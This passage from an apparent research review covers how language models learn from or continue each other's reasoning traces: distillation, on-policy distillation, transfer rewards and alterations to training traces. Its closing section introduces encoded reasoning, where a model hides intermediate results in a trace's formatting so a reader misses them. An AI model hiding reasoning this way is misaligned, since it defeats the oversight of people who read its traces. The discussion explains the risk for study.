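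Coding results looked better, with a top score of 47.3% on the problems that were hard for all the tested models. To see how much of this came from leakage, Li and Goyal also made the models answer immediately, without further reasoning. With 80% of the guide's trace, three of the seven models did at least as well answering immediately as they did when they could continue reasoning, and the other four gained at most 5.4 points from continuing. By that stage the trace evidently contained most of the reasoning needed. With only 20% of the trace, though, OpenThinker3-1.5B scored 29.4% when it could continue and 10.4% when it could not, so some receivers' own reasoning does help.

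These low scores seem to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that partial traces help on average, often before the answer appears. But the two studies chose different problems. Cheng and colleagues included many the receivers could solve alone, while Li and Goyal kept only those the receiver almost never solved. When Li and Goyal gave models openings for problems they always solved alone, the models got 98% to 100% right.

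Li and Goyal conclude that the receiver's ability sets the limit, rather than any mismatch between the two models. Results on the easy problems can't confirm this, because a receiver could solve them while ignoring the opening. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which learned to reason partly from the traces of Qwen3-235B, so that model's reasoning should be familiar to it. Yet it solved only 25.6% of its hard problems with Qwen3-235B as the guide, compared with 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1.

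Von Recum and colleagues found similar evidence by interrupting traces 30% of the way through and having a different model continue. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights had begun the trace, and on 99.3% when it had begun the trace itself. The small model recovered on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% with its own. On these problems, which both models could solve, recovery depended much more on which model finished the trace than on which one started it.

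Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-0.6B the openings of traces by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. With as little as 20% of a trace, the small model began to solve problems it had failed before. The paper's accuracy figures cover the whole exam and include any openings that already contain the answer, so they don't contradict the 9.2% ceiling.

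Their analysis of individual traces suggests why the choice of problems matters so much. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that a model will reach the correct answer from it, and they estimate this by sampling 128 continuations. The potential often stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps at a single step. One of their examples, from AIME 1989, depends on the identity

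n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

With n = 28, this identity gives 869 as the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. An opening that contains the identity greatly helps a receiver that can do the remaining arithmetic. If a problem needs several such ideas, a receiver given one may still get stuck at the next.

### How training affects recovery

Models with similar test scores can differ greatly in how well they recover, so Li and Goyal looked for the cause in their training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights on correct traces from one of three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B was by far the worst at recovering. After the first 300 training steps, its students also recovered significantly less often than the other teachers' students, although they did about as well on ordinary problems and with guidance. Students with 7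 billion weights showed the same pattern.

Every training trace was correct, so the students can't have learned this weakness from wrong answers. Li and Goyal think it comes from the teacher's style of reasoning, but they did not isolate the feature responsible. Recovery is one of several traits a student can pick up from its teacher this way.

Reinforcement learning reversed most of the damage. Once further fine-tuning had stopped helping AM-Thinking-32B's two smaller students, Li and Goyal trained them on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Recovery rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Scores on ordinary problems rose by 5.4 to 7.6 points and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7.

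They suggest that fine-tuning trains a model only on successful reasoning, while in reinforcement learning it also makes mistakes and earns a reward when it recovers from them. They didn't test this explanation, but results from some publicly released models fit it. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, which both add reinforcement learning to R1-Qwen-1.5B, recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original. However, AM-Thinking-32B also went through reinforcement learning and still recovers badly.

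The amount of training data may matter too. LIMO-32B, the worst at recovering, was trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples. When Li and Goyal trained small models on 600 to 800 such examples, recovery varied widely between saved versions of the same model, even when their ordinary scores were similar. With about 8,000 examples, recovery varied much less.

### Rewarding traces that another model can finish

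Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, train the provider instead of the receiver. During reinforcement learning, the provider writes a full trace and an answer. Software cuts the trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a receiver whose weights stay fixed continues from there. The provider's reward is

R = a R_ans + R_fmt + t R_trans

R_ans is 1 if the provider's own answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R_trans, the transfer reward, is 1 if the receiver reaches the correct answer from the cut trace and 0 otherwise. R_fmt rewards the required layout. In the main experiment, a was 0.1 and t was 1, so the receiver's success counted ten times as much as the provider's own.

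The provider was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the receiver was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table compares the provider before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after training with the transfer reward. It shows the percentage of correct answers, first for single attempts and then for the most common answer among 64 attempts.

| Test | Single: before | Single: ordinary | Single: transfer | Of 64: before | Of 64: ordinary | Of 64: transfer |
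|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |

The transfer reward gave modest but consistent gains over ordinary training. With it, the provider reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 steps instead of 100, and each step needed only about 7% more computation. The traces also became easier for the receiver to finish, wherever the researchers cut them. Under ordinary training, the traces became harder to finish in the later stages, even though the provider's accuracy held steady.

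The benefit seems to depend on which models are paired. When Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the receiver, the provider's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, lower than the 76.2% it reached with ordinary training. When the provider was Llama-3.1-8B, the transfer reward lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.0% to 45.0%, although the most common of 64 answers was right more often.

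The reward also doesn't prevent answer leakage. A provider could earn it by stating the answer early, and a trace cut at 90% may well contain the answer anyway. Higher transfer scores are therefore weak evidence that the provider has learned to write steps other models can build on.

### Small and large models that take turns

Some systems have a small and a large model take turns on one reasoning trace to save time. They extend speculative decoding, an older method in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and a large one checks them, without changing the large model's output probabilities. SpecReason (2025) works with whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The small model writes a step, the large model scores it from 0 to 9, and if the score is below 7, the large model writes the step itself. A step is usually the text up to the next blank line, as in *ConfSpec* (2026), a later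 system of the same type. According to *SSR* (2025), SpecReason ran 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as the large model alone and raised accuracy by up to 9.9%.

Scoring a step is less reliable than checking tokens. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that QwQ-32B rejected 56.8% of a small model's steps on AIME 2024, but also 53.4% of its own. The many calls to the large model can also cancel the savings. In the paper's test with the small model on a local computer and DeepSeek-V3.1 accessed over the internet, SpecReason was 22% slower and 42% more expensive than DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

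TrigReason calls the large model in only three situations. First, the large model writes the first 20 steps before the small model takes over. Second, it rewrites a step if the small model gave unusually high probabilities to the tokens in it. For one of the small models, this means that more than 85% of the tokens in the step each had a probability above about 0.95. Third, the large model writes a step when the small one has used words such as "wait" or "hmm" in several steps in a row. A single "wait" may help a model recover, but a run of them can mean that it is stuck.

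Zhao and colleagues tested TrigReason on four pairs of models. Its average accuracy was 105.8% of the large model's on AIME 2024, 104.7% on AIME 2025 and 99.6% on graduate-level science questions. When the large model was DeepSeek-V3.1, accessed over the internet, the small model wrote 59.4% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. TrigReason took 43.9% less time and cost 73.3% less than SpecReason, which works out to about 31% less time and 62% less cost than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

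Accuracy fell by 25.4 points without the large model's opening, but by only about two points when the opening was shortened from 20 steps to 10. This fits the evidence that a small model can continue from a good start if it can handle the remaining steps, especially if a stronger model can take over the hardest ones.

The main tests limited reasoning to 8,192 tokens, which makes the comparison with the large model alone less impressive. With its usual settings, the system scored about 30% on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B, one of the large models in these pairs, scored 79.6% on the same exam in Li and Goyal's study, which allowed about 32,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that the large model pulled ahead of both TrigReason and SpecReason as they raised the limit. Taking turns is therefore better suited to cases where time or money is short than to cases where accuracy matters most.

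It is also unclear how best to decide when the large model should step in. Zhao and colleagues support their confidence rule by reporting that 94.6% of the small models' faulty traces contained an overconfident step, while only 38.1% of all steps were overconfident. These two figures are not comparable, because if 38.1% of steps are overconfident, almost any trace of ten or more steps will contain one, whether or not it goes wrong. Accuracy fell when they switched the rule off, but the rule hands about a quarter of the steps to a better model, which would help whichever steps it handed over. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (October 2026) reports that a model can be confident on a wrong path, or uncertain when it can still recover, and that how its confidence changes over the whole trace predicts failure better.

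## What does a model gain by training on another model's reasoning?

A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces usually gets much better at similar problems, with far less compute than reinforcement learning alone would need. The gain depends on how well the teacher and student match. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, a stronger teacher left the student no better off, or made it worse.

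### The procedure

The basic procedure is the one Ho and colleagues used: sample the teacher's traces for questions with known answers, discard those that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune the student on the rest. Write q for the question, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the trace and the answer that follows it, and p_S for the student's probabilities. Fine-tuning reduces the loss

L = − Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

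A token that the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Training therefore makes its largest changes where the teacher wrote something the student was unlikely to write.

A hand-over needs a new trace from the provider for every question. Distillation changes the student's weights, so the developer pays for the teacher's reasoning only once.

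Two 2022 papers, one by Ho and colleagues and the other titled *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, trained students on reasoning from teachers that wrote it out only when prompted. The students improved a lot but remained weak, and the approach soon drew criticism. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) cites a 2023 paper that found students can copy a teacher's style and confidence without becoming as accurate.

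In January 2025, DeepSeek had a much stronger teacher, an intermediate version of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company sampled several of its responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation. The mathematical examples averaged about 6,100 tokens each. Creating the data took 5,000 hours of processor time, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

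DeepSeek then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on these examples, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. That was three times the score of GPT-4o, a leading model that doesn't produce long reasoning traces. The 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning compared

DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone to find out whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. The table gives the results in percent and includes QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size, for comparison. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

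| Model | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2024, most common of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test. One reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions the model produces itself, whereas a teacher's traces include solutions the student would never have found. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights. Their AIME scores barely improved, and the models began to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer.

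*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls such comparisons "apples-to-oranges", because distillation gives the student new resources while reinforcement learning uses only what the model already has. The student's costs don't include the expensive training of R1, which has 671 billion weights. This may not matter to a developer who can download R1, but somebody has to train the first teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

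### How many traces does a student need?

Others soon showed that a student could gain a great deal from far fewer traces. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

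Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when software stopped the model from ending its trace early and added the word "Wait" instead. The test has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each once, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. The improvement is too large to be luck, but smaller differences on this test mean little.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept traces with wrong answers, and only 53.6% of their 1,000 traces ended correctly. That raises the question of which features of a trace help a model learn, which later experiments have tested directly. The choice of questions seemed to matter, because AIME scores fell by about 30% on average when they selected 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety.

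*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used a similarly small set, R1's responses to the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. It compared fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-32B base model on these responses with applying reinforcement learning to the same model. Distillation did better, which the paper attributes to more flexible reasoning.

More data can still help. Muennighoff and colleagues saw no substantial gain from training on all 59,000 examples, but Thinking Machines, an American AI company, found steady gains over a much larger range. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on OpenThoughts-3, a public collection of questions with traces by QwQ-32B. After 400,000 questions, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. Beyond the first 50,000 to 100,000 questions, each further gain of the same size took several times as much data as the one before, and the company estimated that 70% would take about two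 million questions. The two results may be compatible, because Thinking Machines used a much smaller student with no earlier training in following instructions, and one attempt at each of AIME's 30 problems would not reveal a small gain.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on traces has a weakness that gets worse as the traces get longer. During training, the student learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding text, but when it answers a new question, it has to continue from its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, its training offers no example of how to continue, and its errors may compound.

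Suppose a student makes an average of one such slip per thousand tokens, and each slip is independent of the others. The chance of writing a 6,000-token trace without a slip is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%, so even a good imitator will almost always depart from the teacher's reasoning at some point. This fits Li and Goyal's finding that students recovered better from distractions after reinforcement learning.

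On-policy distillation keeps the teacher but trains on text by the student ("on-policy" means that a model learns from its own output). The student writes an attempt, and the teacher then computes how probable it would have made each token at that point. With p_T for the teacher's probabilities, the loss for a token yₜ is

ℓₜ = log p_S(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_T(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training makes a token less probable if the teacher rated it lower than the student did, and more probable if the teacher rated it higher. The average of this loss over all the tokens v that the student might have chosen is the reverse KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler:

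KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

The reverse KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. It is called "reverse" because it weights the differences between the models by the student's probabilities. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text reduces the forward version, which weights them by the teacher's probabilities. The forward version mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to text the teacher might write, while the reverse version mainly penalises it for writing text the teacher would not.

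In the pens problem, the first step is to divide 9 by 12. Suppose the student writes "9 × 12 = 108" instead, and that the two models gave these probabilities to two of the tokens:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| × | 0.50 | 0.10 | log(0.50 / 0.10) = 1.61 |
| 108 | 0.98 | 0.99 | log(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.01 |

Nearly all of the loss falls on the wrong operation. 108 gets no penalty because it is the obvious continuation of "9 × 12 =". Suppose the only other option was "÷", to which the student gave a probability of 0.50 and the teacher 0.90. Writing it would have given a loss of log(0.50 / 0.90) = −0.59, which counts as a reward. The reverse KL divergence at that point is the average of the two losses, 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51.

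Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a student's real attempt at a question about how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to tokens that began the misleading phrases and none to the wrong final answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given that whole attempt a single score. Thinking Machines compares this to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move the beginner makes.

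On-policy distillation dates from 2023, but it became prominent with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in 2025. The Qwen team started with a model that had already learned from a teacher's traces and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800 processor hours.

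Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own student, which had reached 60% after 400,000 questions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 questions, raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that this took a ninth of the computing that the two-million-question fine-tuning run would have needed if the teacher's traces already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them first. The company never carried out that run, so the Qwen comparison is firmer evidence because both of its compute figures come from actual training.

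A third experiment compares the compute needed to find a way to reason with the compute needed to pass it on. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for the original model. The student caught up in fewer than ten steps, using roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth of the compute. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning seems to go into searching for an approach that works, and a student can skip that search once another model has found one.

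### When a stronger teacher does not help

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and, separately, compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen2.5-3B as the teacher. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

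| Student's weights | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights learned more from short traces, and larger ones learned more from long traces. Four Llama students showed the same pattern. Teacher size mattered less for small students. Only the smallest student in each family did clearly worse with the larger teacher, and the Qwen student with 3 billion weights did about equally well with either.

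The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, higher than when trained on either kind alone.

Despite these results, small students can evidently learn from long traces, though they may need more examples and more knowledge of the subject to begin with. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, learned from long traces and scored 83.9% on MATH-500. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many examples as the experiments above and started from a version of Qwen that had extra training in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that long traces put such a specialised model at much less of a disadvantage.

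A teacher can also fail for reasons unrelated to the student's size. By 2026, the developers of several model families, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, were using on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested when it works.

The student in the main comparison was R1-Qwen-1.5B, and it had two possible teachers. JustRL-1.5B is the student model after further reinforcement learning, while R1-Qwen-7B is larger and slightly better at mathematics. The student made up more than 80% of the difference between itself and JustRL-1.5B when that model was the teacher, but it did not improve at all with R1-Qwen-7B.

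The researchers then reversed the direction and made JustRL-1.5B the student. When the teacher was R1-Qwen-1.5B, the weaker model it had come from, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, as one would expect. It fell to almost exactly the same level when the teacher was R1-Qwen-7B, even though that model scored higher than the student.

Both R1-Qwen models had learned from the same 800,000 examples. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two models reason in much the same way, and that the larger one scores higher because it fits those examples better but has nothing new to teach the student. On-policy distillation moves the student towards the teacher's way of reasoning whether or not that is an improvement, so a teacher's test score is a poor guide to how much the student will gain from it.

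The opposite problem arises when the two models reason too differently. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no training in reasoning, learned less from the standard Qwen3-4B than from a 4-billion-weight teacher that had gone straight from basic training to reinforcement learning, although the two teachers were about equally good. The second teacher's most probable next tokens overlapped more with the student's. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the standard teacher's responses before starting on-policy distillation gave much better results, so the older method is still useful as preparation for the newer one.

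Long traces can also make training unstable. When Li, Zuo and colleagues varied the maximum length of the student's attempts, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training tended to break down late in the run. In the longest attempts, the disorder began at the end of the text and spread towards the start.

A hand-over experiment suggests why. The researchers cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the teacher continue them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher was 37 percentage points more likely than the student to reach the right answer. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 2 points. A teacher that can't correct an attempt is unlikely to provide useful guidance on the next token. However, the experiment used only attempts that ran past 16,000 tokens, and many of those were probably beyond recovery, so the teacher's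 advantage may shrink more slowly in ordinary attempts.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues likewise found in *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* that the training signal is stronger near the start of a trace. That suggests generating shorter attempts could save money, since generating long ones is a large part of the method's cost.

### Teachers that can see the solution

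Developers usually choose as teachers models trained to solve problems, which is not the same skill as explaining them. The Japanese company Sakana AI trained models specifically to explain. As Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe it, the teacher receives both the question q and the correct solution s, and has to write an explanation e that leads from one to the other. Its reward is

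R = R_sol − λ R_gap

To calculate R_sol, software gives the question and the explanation to a student model and measures how probable the student then makes the tokens of the solution:

R_sol = average of log p_S(s | q, e) + α × (the lowest value for any token)

This term alone would reward answer leakage. In the pens problem, a teacher could write "the answer is 15 pounds" and make the solution almost certain without explaining anything. The other term, R_gap, guards against this by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities at each token of the explanation. The teacher has the solution, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. R_gap is the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities plus α times the largest. A student that had seen no working would give the number 15 a very low probability, so R_gap would penalize the teacher for writing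 it. Including the lowest and largest values stops a long, easy explanation from hiding one impossible step.

The teacher had only 7 billion weights. Sakana fine-tuned new students on the teacher's unedited explanations of up to 17,000 problems. For comparison, the Bespoke models learned from edited R1 traces on the same number of problems. Scores are in percent.

| Student and number of examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
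|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, before training | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| Bespoke, 17,000 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 |
| Sakana, 17,000 | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 |
| 32 billion weights, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Bespoke, 1,000 | 46.7 | 92.6 | 57.5 |
| Sakana, 1,000 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 60.1 |
| Bespoke, 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| Sakana, 17,000 | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 |

Sakana's students scored higher in every comparison. With 17,000 examples, however, the difference on AIME is a single problem, and the most convincing advantage is the larger student's with 1,000 examples. The small teacher had also learned from R1, because Sakana briefly fine-tuned it on Bespoke Labs' public set of R1 reasoning traces before the reinforcement learning. Even so, a teacher with 7 billion weights matched one with 671 billion. It could do this because it never had to solve the problems, so the method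 works only for questions whose solutions are already known.

If seeing the solution makes a weak model into a good teacher, a model might be able to teach itself. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) sets this up with one set of weights in both roles:

p_T(y | q, s) = p(y | q, s)  and  p_S(y | q) = p(y | q)

The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher is also given the reference solution and scores each token of that attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is like a pupil reading the worked solution and then going back over their own attempt.

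Self-distillation from a teacher that sees the solution seems to make reasoning models less accurate. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested it on five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. On three sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by up to 17% of its starting value. It fell further when the teacher saw more of the solution, and the drop was largest when the models could write long traces. A larger model used as an ordinary teacher improved the students, but letting it see the solution undid the gains.

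Kaur and colleagues trace the problem to the points where a student might stop and reconsider. An ordinary teacher often rates a token such as "wait" highly there, but a teacher that can see the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it penalises such tokens. After training with such a teacher, the models checked their work, backtracked and expressed doubt less often, even after accounting for their shorter traces. Von Recum and colleagues had seen a similar loss of accuracy when a paraphrase removed expressions of doubt from a trace.

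Sakana's teachers also see the solution, but their reward penalises them for writing text to which the student assigns low probability. Self-distillation has no such penalty and trains the student to sound as if it knew the answer. This difference might explain why Sakana's method works and self-distillation does harm, although nobody has compared them directly. Students without training in long reasoning benefit from self-distillation more reliably, perhaps because they start with less of a habit of reconsidering and so have less to lose.

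### Does distillation add abilities or draw out existing ones?

The results with small datasets suggest that distillation mostly draws out what a student can already do. A thousand worked solutions nearly doubled the AIME score of a model with 32 billion weights, though they cannot contain much mathematics that the model had not seen before. Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in which a model learned from a version of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning, but used only one question, the limit of √x (∛(x + 1) − ∛(x − 1)) as x grows. After 5,120 attempts, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024.

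DeepSeek found that a model can improve in this way without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model appeared, so the model could not have picked up long reasoning traces from its training data. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

But these results leave open whether distillation can do more than this. In the single-question experiment, the teacher was a later version of the student, so it had little new knowledge to pass on. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* reports that passing on ways of reasoning without new knowledge improves accuracy on easier questions but lowers it on the hardest ones, much as reinforcement learning does. If so, a student that gets better at the hardest questions has probably learned new knowledge from its teacher.

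DeepSeek's comparison of the two 32-billion-weight models gives some support to this view. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 60.0% on AIME when taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem, while the distilled model scored 72.6% with one attempt. If distillation only made a model more consistent, taking the most common answer should have brought the first model close to the distilled one. This is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes find the right answer without giving it most often.

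What a student can learn also depends on the type of distillation. Fine-tuning uses text from outside, so it can teach a student to write things it would never have written. On-policy distillation scores only what the student writes, so it cannot easily introduce a fact or method that never comes up in the student's attempts. Thinking Machines saw this difference when it trained Qwen3-8B with both methods. Fine-tuning on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary conversations raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then brought instruction-following back to 83%. The student kept what it had learned about the documents, scoring 41% on those questions, even though the teacher had not been trained on them.

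## Which part of the reasoning does the teaching?

Experiments that alter the training traces and measure how much worse the student does suggest that it learns mainly from how the steps of a trace build on one another. The student can tolerate many wrong numbers, and it learns about as well when another model has reworded the trace. Shortening the trace lowers accuracy somewhat, most of all in medicine, where the reasoning depends on many facts.

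### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematical traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They also fine-tuned the original model separately on altered traces, changing either the content of the steps or which steps appeared and in what order.

In the pens problem, replacing about half of the digits at random might give this:

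> One pen costs 9 ÷ 47 = 0.31 pounds. So 20 pens cost 86 × 0.95 = 12 pounds.

Shuffling the steps would give this:

> So 20 pens cost 20 × 0.75 = 15 pounds. One pen costs 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 pounds.

The trace with random digits still follows a sensible plan, though its sums are wrong. Every statement in the shuffled trace is true, but the price of 0.75 appears before it has been explained. The table gives the students' average scores on four mathematics tests, in percent.

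| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All expressions such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
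| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Differences of two or three points mean little here, since removing only a fifth of the expressions such as "wait" gave a lower average (62.3) than removing all of them. Structural changes had much larger effects. A student trained on fully shuffled traces was no better than the untrained model, and one trained on steps from other problems was 12 points worse.

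These students learned to use the words of careful reasoning without reasoning any better. The student trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was three points lower.

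Training on correct solutions alone can make a model worse. Li, Cao and colleagues found this when they deleted all the reasoning steps from their training examples but kept the full explanation of each final solution. Training on short worked solutions from a public dataset also lowered the score on MATH-500, from 84.8% to 70.4%. The useful part of a long trace therefore seems to include the false starts and corrections that a tidy solution leaves out.

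The paper's subtitle says that structure matters and content does not, which is too strong. When every digit was random, the student could hardly solve anything. A little arithmetic suggests why 70% was so much less harmful. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so with 70% of digits replaced, the correct digit still appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07, so the correct digit is still by far the most likely. Fine-tuning teaches the student these probabilities. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the student learns to write random numbers. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that students can learn from noisy content, but it doesn't show that they can learn without correct content.

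Two of the structural changes also altered the content. Deleting steps removes information, and steps from another problem are about the wrong subject. Shuffling was the only one that changed just the order. The researchers also did not try keeping the order of a trace while replacing its good mathematical ideas with bad ones.

*Shape of Thought* offers another explanation for why flawed traces can teach. Text written by a language model is closer to what the student would write, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer often contains many valid steps. In a test of the idea about closeness, a language model paraphrased reasoning written by people, and students learned more from the paraphrases. This fits the finding by Li, Zuo and colleagues that a student learned more from a teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped with its own. Closeness may also help explain why shuffling does harm,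 since a shuffled trace would have low probability under the student model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because random digits would also have low probability, and a large number of them did little harm.

Li, Cao and colleagues also tried LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA gave results about as good as full fine-tuning while training fewer than 5% as many weights. Earlier research had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, so the student was probably learning how to organise knowledge it already had.

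### Rewording the trace

A trace might also carry information in its exact wording or formatting, which is called encoded reasoning. For example, a model could use a numbered list to record one intermediate result or a bulleted list to record another, and then use that choice later. Someone reading the trace would see ordinary mathematics and miss the hidden information. Reinforcement learning might encourage this, since it rewards whatever helps the model reach the right answer.

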